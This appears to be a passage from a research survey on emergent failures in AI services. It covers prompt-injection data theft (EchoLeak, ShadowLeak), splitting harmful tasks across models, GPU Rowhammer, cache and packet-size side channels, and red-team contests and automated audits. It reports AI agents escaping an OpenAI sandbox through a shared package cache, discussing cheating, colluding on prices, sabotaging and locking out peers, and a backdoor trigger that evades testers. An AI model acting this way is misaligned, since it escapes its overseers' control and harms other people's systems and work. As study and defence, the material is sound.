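Anthropic needed much longer to understand a series of faults in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* blames the engineered parts of its service for all of them. The company runs Claude on three kinds of chip and aims for answers of the same quality from each. Some users were getting worse answers, and only one of the three faults was clearly emergent:

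| Fault | Parts involved | Began | Fixed or rolled back | Emergent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | A routing error, then a routine change in how the service spread its load | 5 August | From 4 September | In part |
| Answers contained stray characters, such as Thai in an English reply | A wrong setting on one group of servers | 25 August | 2 September | No |
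| The model sometimes lost its best candidate for the next word | New selection code, a compiler, and a fast approximate search | 25–26 August | 4 and 12 September | Yes |

The routing error was a plain defect that at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. The change of 29 August was harmless by itself, but with the routing error in place it sent more ordinary requests to the wrong servers. Two days later, in the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, the next one was likely to go to the same server.

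The third fault had a longer history. Claude writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token and picking from the most likely ones. In December 2024, engineers noticed that on Google's chips the most likely token was occasionally missing from the candidates. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit ones, so they could give different results for which token was most likely.

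Suppose, to simplify, that one step calculates a highest probability of 0.2995, and the next step keeps every token with at least that probability. If the second step uses a copy rounded to 0.2988, it discards the best token. Each step works acceptably on its own, and the error arises only when they are combined. The compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code for the chip, caused the mismatch by converting some steps to 32 bits to save time. Anthropic later established that this was expected behaviour for one of the compiler's settings.

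The engineers first added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But it had also been hiding a second fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for some configurations and batch sizes. Removing the workaround exposed that fault, so a sound repair of one part made the whole service worse.

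The suspect part was difficult to test. The approximate method gave correct answers on an ordinary processor, but on Google's chips its behaviour depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Isolating the part to study it could make the fault disappear.

Users began complaining in early August, but their reports looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month. By then the first fault had been active for about three weeks, and Anthropic fixed it 30 days after it began. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints pointed to no single cause. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which kept its benchmark scores up. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately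 connected them to that day's change in load balancing.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An AI assistant that handles somebody's email may be able to read private data, take in text from strangers, and send information out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The model may follow instructions in a stranger's message because it receives all text as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably tell whose instructions it should follow. An attacker can therefore make the assistant collect private data and send it out. Willison had earlier coined the term "prompt injection" for the underlying problem of mixing trusted and untrusted text.

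This theft requires all three abilities. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted text the attacker has no way to influence the system, and without outside communication the data stays where it is. A tester who tried each ability alone, and then each pair, would find no theft.

The guarantees of the engineered parts also still hold. The retrieval system returns relevant messages, and the permissions let the assistant read only what its user may read. As in Spectre, the victim reads data it is allowed to read. The difference is that nobody could reliably guarantee that the model would treat a stranger's text only as information.

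Willison listed 14 products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Slack and others in which people had reported such thefts between April 2023 and February 2025, and added three more from the weeks before the post. Vendors promptly fixed nearly all of them, usually by blocking the route by which stolen data could leave. Those fixes don't protect people who assemble their own assistants from tools by different makers, as the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, encourages. Each maker can test its own tool, but a user can choose about 166 million sets of three from 1,000 tools.

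The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a worker's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a product in real service. An outsider only had to send an email. If the worker later asked Copilot a question and it retrieved that email, Copilot could put confidential material into its answer in a form that made the worker's software send it to the outsider, without the worker clicking on anything.

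Microsoft had anticipated parts of this. One filter looked for suspicious instructions in incoming text, another removed outside links from answers, and a third protection allowed the display to contact only approved sites. The first two had gaps of their own, so their failures were ordinary defects. The third failed because the approved list included a Microsoft service that would fetch material from other addresses on request. The list and the service each worked as designed, but together they gave the display a way to reach unapproved sites.

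Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw and reported it in January 2025. Microsoft finished the repair in May, and the public learned of the flaw in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The data left from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so an employer monitoring its own network might not detect the leak. The researchers who found the flaw succeeded in all their repeated tests.

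### Safe models in the wrong company

One company chose the parts in these products, but an attacker can also combine models from different makers, which no maker can prevent alone. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt studied this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), using models that are now several generations old. A strong model refuses harmful requests, while a weak model accepts them but lacks the skill to carry them out. Many harmful tasks consist of a hard but harmless part and an easy but harmful part, so an attacker can give the first to the strong model and the second to the weak one.

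In one experiment, researchers asked models for programs containing a deliberate security hole, using 100 programming questions with three possible holes each. Llama 2 70B, the weaker model, succeeded in 2% of the 300 cases when it worked in one step and 3.3% when it worked in two. Claude 3 Opus, the stronger model, never succeeded, because it nearly always refused. Together, the two models succeeded in 43% of cases. The two-step tests of each model alone show that splitting the task was not enough without a second model.

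Not every pair in the study fits the rule for emergent failures. Another weak model, Mistral 7B, succeeded in 24% of cases by itself and in 50% with Claude's help, so it was already unsafe on this test alone. The results also depend on GPT-4's judgments of whether each program worked and contained the hole, and on questions that Claude wrote. Jones and colleagues argue that errors in judging are unlikely to explain such large differences.

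The strong model never produced anything harmful in these experiments, so refusing harmful requests more reliably would not have helped. Its developers would have to consider what its harmless answers make possible when combined with every other available model, and that can change whenever someone releases a new one.

A hacking group later used the same idea with a single model. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group, which Anthropic called GTG-1002, had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to other copies of Claude. Anthropic's safeguards failed because the harm came from the combination of the pieces.

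### Teams of agents

An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools as it goes. By 2026 companies were running agents in large groups, and had begun to measure how groups differ from their members. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several experiments in which each agent acted more or less sensibly and the group did badly:

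| Task | What each agent did | What happened to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two options after a discussion, such as whom to hire | Knew some facts that the other three did not | With most models the majority chose the better option only 17–36% of the time |
| Run jobs on a system with limited capacity | Kept asking for a place, up to 30 times a second | In one run, 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs |
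| Sell the same goods as several competitors | Tried to maximise its own profit | With a private channel, the sellers had agreed on minimum prices by the third round |
| Translate a shared program into another programming language | Followed its instruction, unaware that two others had different target languages | The agents sabotaged one another's work |

The first experiment is the clearest example of an emergent failure among agents. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. When the same facts were divided among four agents, the group usually failed. The facts all four had supported the wrong option, and the agents either never mentioned the decisive ones or gave them too little weight once a consensus had formed. Groups of people make the same mistake. With Mythos 5, the strongest model in this test, groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, so the failure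 may shrink as models improve.

Better models did not always behave better, however. In the translation experiment, which Anthropic based on something it had seen in real use, 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, whereas with two older models most ended by force or never settled. But the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce. All three agents had reasonable instructions, so nobody reading them one at a time could have found anything wrong.

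Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice. In a project with 30 agents, 18 independently gave their separate lines of work exactly the same name. Adding more copies as a safeguard therefore helps less than adding more people would, just as comparing five processors can't reveal a mistake that all five share. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) had listed this weakness a year earlier, along with agents that reinforce one another's errors and agents whose individually reasonable aims lead to a poor result for everyone.

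In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested a more everyday arrangement, in which several people each have an agent and the agents share something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. They used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba with simulated users. In all four environments, the group did worse with one agent per person than with a single agent serving everyone. Some agents stalled as the team grew, and some overrode other people's requests. The researchers rescued more of the failed food orders by blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages than by running the orders again.

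All of this evidence comes from simulations, and large teams can also work very well. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. In Anthropic's first project of this kind, early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project. This time they recorded tasks and results in a shared database. The task also suits a team unusually well, because a proof checker verifies each piece and a proved statement stays true whatever anyone builds on it. Few other properties of a team's work are preserved so reliably when the pieces are combined. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents which each accept correction can form a group that does not. This is similar to McCullough's secure systems, which leaked once they were connected.

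### A shared cache that became a message board

The most serious incident of 2026 involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) traces it to May, when OpenAI was training a model to collaborate with other agents and to keep trying when a task seemed impossible. Some of its tasks really were impossible. For example, a task might need internet access that OpenAI had forgotten to provide. Persistence is useful, and an impossible task on its own normally wastes only some computing time. But together they give an agent a reason to look for a way out of its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it runs.

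The agents were supposed to work independently, but they could all reach a cache of software packages, and they began leaving messages for one another there. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of agents ran in the July period. Of these, 1,196 found the message board, and more than 700 used it to discuss how to cheat on their tasks. Between 8 and 20 July, agents broke out of OpenAI's systems and into those of several other organisations.

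The messages were in English or something close to it, on OpenAI's own machines, and OpenAI didn't notice what was happening for about two months. According to Anderson, OpenAI cleared the original board without realizing what it was, and the agents later set up another.

The loss of isolation comes close to being an emergent failure. Engineers had separated the agents but had also given them a shared store, which undid the separation, as Lampson's covert channels had undone the separation between programs. But Anderson describes agents using a package manager that they had already compromised, so that part was not simply working as designed. The misconduct is a weaker example because the individual agents were not known to be safe. Agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off some monitoring for these tests and was using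 models that refused fewer hacking requests.

The group still made matters worse, because agents used techniques that others had posted, and some gave their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. OpenAI thinks that training agents to work under the direction of other agents helped make them so deferential. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI treats the causes as mostly ordinary, and argues that they go deeper. Both views can be partly right, since a shared store that agents can write to is an ordinary security problem, but nobody has a standard fix for agents that adopt one another's goals.

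The UK AI Security Institute reported another breach of isolation in August. While it was testing Mythos 5 on hacking tasks, copies of the model in separate test runs coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other copies had created.

### When the surprise is inside the model

Another group of failures has a similar name but a different structure. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and did not warn the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as recommending dangerous acts or saying that AI should rule over people. The original GPT-4o did not do this.

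This effect did not appear when the researchers trained the model on secure code, or on the same insecure code with examples in which the user had asked for it for a computer security class. So the insecure code alone was not enough to change the model's general behaviour, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered. The researchers also trained a version to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. Its other bad behaviour then appeared mainly with that phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have passed the model.

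Betley and colleagues changed a single part rather than connecting two tested ones. They trained a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and its behavior changed broadly, with the model becoming hostile as well. In EchoLeak, an engineer can point to the place where the approved list met the service that got around it. The retrained model has no such place, because nobody designed a boundary between how it writes code and how it responds to people, or specified what may cross it.

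The GPT-4o update falls between the two kinds. OpenAI combined changes that it had tested separately, as the rule requires, but they interacted inside the learned part, where nobody could observe them. So OpenAI could say afterwards only that each change "may have played a part". Anthropic's engineers, by contrast, reduced their compiler problem to a short piece of code that reproduced it, which they sent to the compiler's maintainers.

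## Do caching, speculation and bit flips cause the same failures in AI services?

Bit flips damage AI services just as they damage other computers, because models run on graphics processors (GPUs) whose memory is also DRAM. The similarity is weaker for caching and speculation. AI services use software techniques that resemble both, and these can reveal something about another person's text through response times or message sizes. In most published cases, though, an outsider can only confirm a guess, whereas Meltdown let attackers copy memory directly.

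### Reusing work on shared beginnings

In the usual language model design, the calculation for each token in a prompt depends only on the tokens before it, so two prompts with the same first thousand tokens need the same calculations for all thousand. Many services keep the results from recent prompts and reuse them when a new prompt begins the same way. This technique, called prompt caching, saves a lot of computing when, for example, a company puts the same long instructions at the start of every request.

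A cache hit should produce the same answer as a miss, but the answer starts sooner. If all customers share one cache, any customer can send text, time the reply, and learn whether someone else recently sent text with the same beginning. The leak requires the cache, the sharing and a measurable time difference together.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 companies that sell access to models through an API, an interface for other companies' software. For each test, they collected 250 response times under each of two conditions. In one, a first account sent a prompt, then a second account sent another with the same beginning. In the other, the second account sent a completely new prompt. The prompts were long strings of random upper- and lower-case letters, so the chance that two new ones shared even their first 15 letters was 1/52¹⁵,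 or less than 10⁻²⁵.

Without caching, both sets of times would follow the same distribution. The researchers counted a difference as real only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tests. They first used one account in both roles, then two accounts in one organisation, and then unrelated accounts, to see how widely each company shared its cache. A test of a chat model cost less than $9.

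In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight of the 17 companies. Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate shared a cache among all customers, though OpenAI did so only for an embedding model, which converts text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Anthropic shared its cache only within an organisation, as its documentation stated, and OpenAI did the same for its chat model. In October, the researchers reported their findings to the companies and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

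The other nine companies may still have been caching prompts, because the test can miss a cache. DeepSeek reports cache hits in its replies, yet the audit found no difference in its response times. DeepSeek gives each user a separate cache, so it wasn't leaking in this way.

Gu and colleagues couldn't extract an unknown prompt one token at a time. One wrong token breaks the match from that point on, and they couldn't reliably detect a single extra cached token. Repeating the measurement is also difficult because sending a text caches it, so the next hit may come from the attacker's own request. Another team had extracted prompts in a simulation, but the simulation had no network delays and the attack needed over 200 measurements per token. Gu and colleagues think extraction may be easier when most of the text is predictable, as in a template with blanks for personal details.

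The simplest mitigation is a separate cache for each user. This should keep much of the saving in computing, since strangers rarely send long texts that begin identically. Isolation has also held up well in processors, and it is easier in AI services because a company can change its own software without waiting for new chips. A company could also delay its fast replies to match its slow ones, which would still save computing but remove the speed benefit for customers.

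### Drafting and checking

Speculative decoding speeds up the writing of the answer. Normally a large model needs one full pass for every token and must choose each token before starting the next. With speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps them up to the first one it rejects. The answers are as accurate as before and arrive two to five times as fast. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) write in *When Speculation Spills Secrets* that speculative execution in processors inspired the technique. They investigated whether speculative decoding also had a weakness like Spectre.

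Researchers found that speculation leaks information about the answer through message sizes. Many chat services send text as they produce it. After a successful draft, they send several tokens together in a large packet, and after a failed one, they send a single token in a small packet. Which drafts succeed depends on the text, so the sequence of packet sizes partly identifies the answer. Encryption hides the words but not the packet sizes, so an internet provider or anyone else who can watch the traffic can see that sequence.

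Wei and colleagues tested this with 50 medical questions. They recorded up to 30 answers to each, trained a classifier on the packet sizes, and had it identify the questions behind new answers. Guessing would be right 2% of the time. The classifier did much better, especially when the model's randomness setting was low:

| Source of the drafts | Questions identified, low randomness | Questions identified, high randomness |
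|---|---|---|
| Stored conversations | 100% | 99.6% |
| A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| Word sequences saved from the model's own output | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| The large model's internal features | 77.6% | 24% |

These figures assume that the eavesdropper knows the exact questions in advance. When ChatGPT reworded them, accuracy fell to between 19% and 40% at best. With a classifier trained on a separate list of common diseases, the eavesdropper named a disease with similar symptoms 23–36% of the time, compared with 6% for random picks from that list.

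The last row of the table comes from a cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the user. Network delays change the timing of packets but not their size. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr had earlier attacked commercial models by timing the gaps between packets. When Wei and colleagues tried that approach on the same server, it identified 14.4% of the questions, and 6.4% under simulated heavy load.

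If the drafts come from stored conversations, a customer can also learn what is in the store, since every accepted draft must have come from there. The researchers recovered about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours. Keeping private data out of the store prevents this.

When every packet was padded to the same size, the eavesdropper did no better than guessing, but the text data in each packet became 230 times as large. Each padded packet carried 1,024 bytes, so an answer sent in 500 packets would still need only about half a megabyte, less than many photographs. Random padding increased the data by at most 8.7 times, but the eavesdropper still identified 27–34% of questions when drafts came from stored conversations. Sending the tokens from 20 rounds together reduced the eavesdropper's accuracy to 9–11% for two of the drafting methods, but only to 52% for stored conversations. It also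 makes the text appear in bursts.

Turning off speculative decoding would stop this leak but not every timing leak. *Time Will Tell* (2024) describes one that occurs in ordinary text generation, because a model takes longer to produce more tokens. *Speedbumps* (2026) studies another problem with speculative decoding, in which inputs designed to make drafts fail remove the speed-up and can slow the service for everyone.

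### How far the likeness to Spectre goes

Speed-ups in both processors and AI services save more time on some data than on other data, and an outsider can measure the difference. But in a Spectre attack, the processor does forbidden work and then cancels it, and AI services do nothing equivalent. The large model rejects bad drafts, but producing them doesn't require forbidden data, and an eavesdropper also learns from the accepted drafts. Percival's 2005 attack is a closer precedent, because one program used a shared cache to monitor another program's normal, permitted work.

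Prompt caches and packet sizes in AI services leak less than Spectre does. Spectre can expose any data that the victim program can read, including data unrelated to its current task. A prompt cache reveals only whether someone recently sent a prompt with a particular beginning, and packet sizes give clues only about the conversation in progress. A clue can still be serious if it suggests that someone has a particular disease.

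Processor caches never change a program's results, but a prompt cache can. When Gu and colleagues repeatedly sent the same text to OpenAI's embedding model, the fast replies differed from most of the slow ones by about one part in 10,000 or less in each number the model returned. They suspect that the cache stored its numbers less precisely. They could therefore have detected this cache by carefully comparing outputs, without timing the replies, whereas comparing outputs can't reveal a processor cache. The cache hits also revealed the model's general design, which OpenAI hadn't published, because only one family of designs can reuse cached work on a shared beginning when the texts end differently.

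### One flipped bit in a model

Many GPUs use GDDR, a kind of DRAM made for moving data quickly. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, reported the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, the RTX A6000 from NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs used for AI. They flipped eight bits across four banks of memory despite a built-in defence that resembled target row refresh. They saw no flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a server GPU with a different type of memory. They explain that their sample was small because manufacturers solder GPU memory in place, so testing more memory means buying more cards.

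A single bit flip can ruin a model. The models in the experiment stored each weight, one of the numbers adjusted in training, in 16 bits. One bit gives the sign, five give a power of two, and ten give the digits. Flipping the highest of the five from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311. Flipping the last of the ten digit bits changes a weight by less than 0.1%.

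The researchers tried four of their flips on five image-recognition models, which had identified 57–80% of test images correctly. Two of the flips changed the highest bit of a weight's exponent (the power of two that sets its scale) and reduced every model's accuracy to about 0.1% or less. The other two changed bits that store the weight's digits, and accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. These were the worst results of 50 attempts, each of which damaged a different weight. With one of the harmful flips, however, eight attempts were enough on average to make a model fail almost completely.

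The attack required error correction to be off, and the attacker and victim had to take turns on one card. It also relied on a popular memory manager that saves time by immediately reusing memory that a program has released. This reuse gave the attacker some control over where the victim's weights were stored.

*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) connects caching to memory faults, because services also keep the cached results of processing prompts in GPU memory. A bit flip there could presumably corrupt the answer to every request that reuses the damaged block. In *Cascade*, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026) showed more generally that attackers can combine weaknesses in hardware, ordinary software and models.

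### Thirteen months of good advice

In July 2025 NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction (The Hacker News, 2025), which would have corrected all eight flips. On the A6000 it takes up about 6% of the memory and slows AI programs by 3–10%, and it is usually off by default on GDDR-based cards. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* notes that newer GPUs with error correction built into the memory chips turn it on automatically.

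*GPUBreach* (2026) observes that people who don't share a GPU, or don't run AI on it, might leave error correction off because nobody had shown an attack that affected them. It then presents such an attack, which corrupts the GPU's translation tables and can give an attacker control of the whole computer. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that two other teams also took over the host computer. Their attacks required turning off the IOMMU, the hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach, but it is often off by default.

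Error correction stopped all of these attacks. Then Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to cause far more flips:

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000, error correction off | Most serious result | Works with error correction on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined models | No |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the computer | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the computer | No |
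| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the computer | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the computer | Yes |

The cards' error correction, like the usual scheme in servers, can repair only one flip per block (16 bytes on these cards), so it works only while flips are rare. If *n* flips fall at random among *m* blocks, about *n*²/2*m* blocks get two. With GPUHammer's eight flips, the chance of even one such block is about one in a million. GPUThor caused about 94,000 flips among the 16.8 million blocks in the four tested banks of an A5000, so the formula predicts about 265 blocks with two flips. The researchers found 306, along with two blocks that had three.

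With error correction on, a double flip makes the A6000 stop every job and wait for a reset. The attack caused about one double flip an hour, enough to keep a cloud machine down 23% of the time. The card also takes about 10 milliseconds to stop after it detects the error, and programs can use the corrupted data before it stops. The researchers took over the host computer during that delay. Meltdown exploited the same kind of delay in a processor's permission check.

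GPUThor caused bit flips on four older workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, but not on the newer GDDR6 cards or the cards with other types of memory that the researchers tried. They could test error correction only on the A6000, because the cloud company that rented them the others didn't let them turn it on.

In new guidance published on 21 August 2026, NVIDIA advised customers to combine error correction with the IOMMU, watch for memory errors, and review how they share GPUs, according to OSG (2026), a network of shared research computers. NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host computer, but Lin and colleagues report that one version of their attack, which uses a triple flip, worked with the IOMMU on. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, the researchers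 say a complete fix requires new hardware, such as stronger error correction or the row counting planned for DDR5.

### Did the designers know the processor record?

The designers of these services could have learned from Spectre, which had been public for about five years when the main papers on speculative decoding appeared in 2023, and from cache-timing attacks, which were much older. Some companies had clearly considered who should share a cache, since Anthropic and OpenAI documented that sharing was limited to one organisation, and DeepSeek that it was limited to one user. But OpenAI applied its limit to the chat model and not to the embedding model, so somebody at the company probably understood the risk but didn't check every product for it. Gu and colleagues don't report why the seven companies shared caches among all their users. The companies may have overlooked the leak or considered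 it too small to matter.

NVIDIA had a more specific warning about the limits of ordinary error correction. The 2014 Rowhammer study had shown those limits, researchers later attacked error-corrected server memory, and in 2025 Lin and colleagues cautioned that future attacks might do the same to GPUs. GPU attacks also developed much as earlier DDR4 attacks had. GPUThor switched from uniform to irregular patterns a year after GPUHammer, as Blacksmith had done after TRRespass.

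Still, NVIDIA's advice worked against every GPU attack known in July 2025, and the company couldn't replace the memory in cards it had already sold. NVIDIA also said in its notice that the risk "varies based on DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings". Like AMD's similar statement about ZenHammer, this left customers to check their own hardware.

Outside researchers made the connection to processors in each case. Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto is an author of the speculative decoding study, GPUHammer and GPUThor. The Stanford team that audited prompt caching cited Meltdown, Spectre and Percival's attack as precedents. People who study language models had therefore learned of the hardware research, but only after companies had started using the shared caches.

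## Which methods find emergent failures in AI systems?

Many of the failures described in the last two sections were found by outsiders who attacked finished products or by users who noticed something wrong. Developers now also run automated audits, in which one AI model tests another, and some engineers design products so that certain failures can't happen. No method covers every failure, mainly because nobody has written down exactly what an AI model should do.

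### Contests for human attackers

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a month-long public red-teaming contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their rules, for example by getting a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. An AI system judged the attempts first, and participants could appeal its decisions to experts from government AI institutes.

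Some participants typed their instructions directly to the agent, and others hid them in material it would read, such as a log file. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions on average, and hidden ones in 27.1%. The scenarios differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the agents were much more vulnerable to attack when the system included outside text.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second contest that allowed only hidden instructions. In most scenarios, the agent also had to conceal what it had done by giving the user a final reply that raised no suspicion.

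| | First contest | Second contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models tested | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Attacks succeeded against every model in both contests. In the second, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. Even 0.5% is high for an agent that reads strangers' messages all day. If attempts succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries. Real attackers usually know less than the contestants, who could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only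 one turn.

The number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. New successes should have become rarer if contestants had been running out of flaws. But the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a successful attack did not necessarily reveal a new flaw, and part of the steady rise may have come from people reusing what worked. Contestants used one template, telling the agent that it was inside a simulation, in 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models.

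These contests had a fairly good oracle. In 39 of the second contest's 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and in most of them a model also scored the agent's reply. But the organisers had to choose the forbidden actions in advance, so contestants looked for new ways to cause known kinds of failure and had no reason to report failures that weren't on the list. In addition, many of the tools were simulated, so they couldn't contain the flaws of a real product. EchoLeak, for example, depended on a real Microsoft service that fetched material from other addresses.

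A newer contest deals with part of this problem. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week bounty for hidden-instruction attacks on agent software that companies use. It also lists six rounds of the second contest between late 2025 and August 2026. Repeating the contest matters because models and attacks change quickly.

In both contests, the prizes came to less than $5 per successful attack. That figure excludes the cost of running the models, the organisers' work, and the time of participants who won nothing.

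### Models that test other models

Developers can't hold a public contest for every new version of a model, so they also automate the search. Anthropic released Petri, a tool for this, in October 2025, and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

A researcher writes a seed instruction in ordinary language. An invented example is "See whether the model admits to a mistake it has made in a company's accounts." A model called the auditor then makes up the company, plays the people in it, simulates any tools the target model tries to use, and continues the conversation over several turns. A judge model scores each transcript for behaviour such as deception or sycophancy, and people read the most worrying ones. In the first large trial, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions.

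Simulation makes rare situations easy to test, because testers don't have to set up a real accounts department. But the simulated mailbox behaves only in ways the auditor model generates. Petri can therefore find a bad interaction between a model and the situation it appears to be in, but not one between two real tools that the simulation replaces.

The target may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against this, along with 70 new scenarios. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how easy it was to distinguish audit transcripts from real use. The tasks were programming problems that tempted a model to cheat, for instance by passing a test without solving the problem. The audits had a "realism win rate" of 4.6%, where about 50% would presumably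 mean that the two kinds of transcript were indistinguishable. Giving the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and program code raised the rate to 32.8%.

The added realism did not significantly change how often the models cheated, so the less realistic audits had probably measured this behaviour reasonably well, though not necessarily others.

### How reliable is the judge?

Petri uses another model's judgment as its oracle, and studies of similar judges suggest that its reliability depends heavily on the question. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviews of scientific papers in which researchers had planted errors. Three models judged whether each review had found the planted error, which they could look up in a list, and their verdicts had correlations of 0.90 to 0.93. When three models judged whether other criticisms, of papers with no planted errors, were justified,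 they had no list to consult, and the correlations were only 0.32 to 0.58.

High agreement can also be misleading when the behaviour in question is rare. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) compared a person's labels with those of an automatic detector, which looked for signs that an agent had carried out a verification step. The person answered "no" for 75 of 81 records. A useless detector that always answered "no" would therefore have agreed with the person 93% of the time. Researchers correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

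κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The useless detector would score 0 and a perfect one 1. The real detector scored 0.29, even though the reviewer could see its answers, which tends to increase agreement.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) avoided that problem by hiding the verdicts. Its three judges looked for agents that did more than the user wanted, and a person checked ten audits for each judge. One judge agreed with the person in only seven of the ten, which the researchers attributed mainly to the person misreading the scoring instructions. They may be right, but if a careful person can misread the instructions, the human labels are an imperfect standard too. Ten audits are also too few to settle much, since seven agreements out of ten are compatible with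 a true agreement rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

None of these studies tested Petri's own judge. They support using a judge to pick out transcripts for people to read, as Petri does, more than they support treating its scores as measurements. But with this approach, people rarely see the failures the judge misses.

### Limiting what untrusted text can do

Engineers can also try to make some failures impossible instead of searching for them. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) took this approach to prompt injection with CaMeL, a system described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. They assumed that a model reading a stranger's text may follow the stranger's instructions, and designed CaMeL to limit the damage if it does.

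Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the minutes of a meeting to the address in Bob's latest email. CaMeL divides the job among two models and an ordinary program:

1. The first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short plan in a restricted programming language: find Bob's latest email, get the address from it, and send the minutes there.
2. The second model reads the email and returns the address. It has no tools, so it can't send anything itself.
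3. The program carries out the plan. It labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it, and checks the labels against a security policy before it uses a tool.

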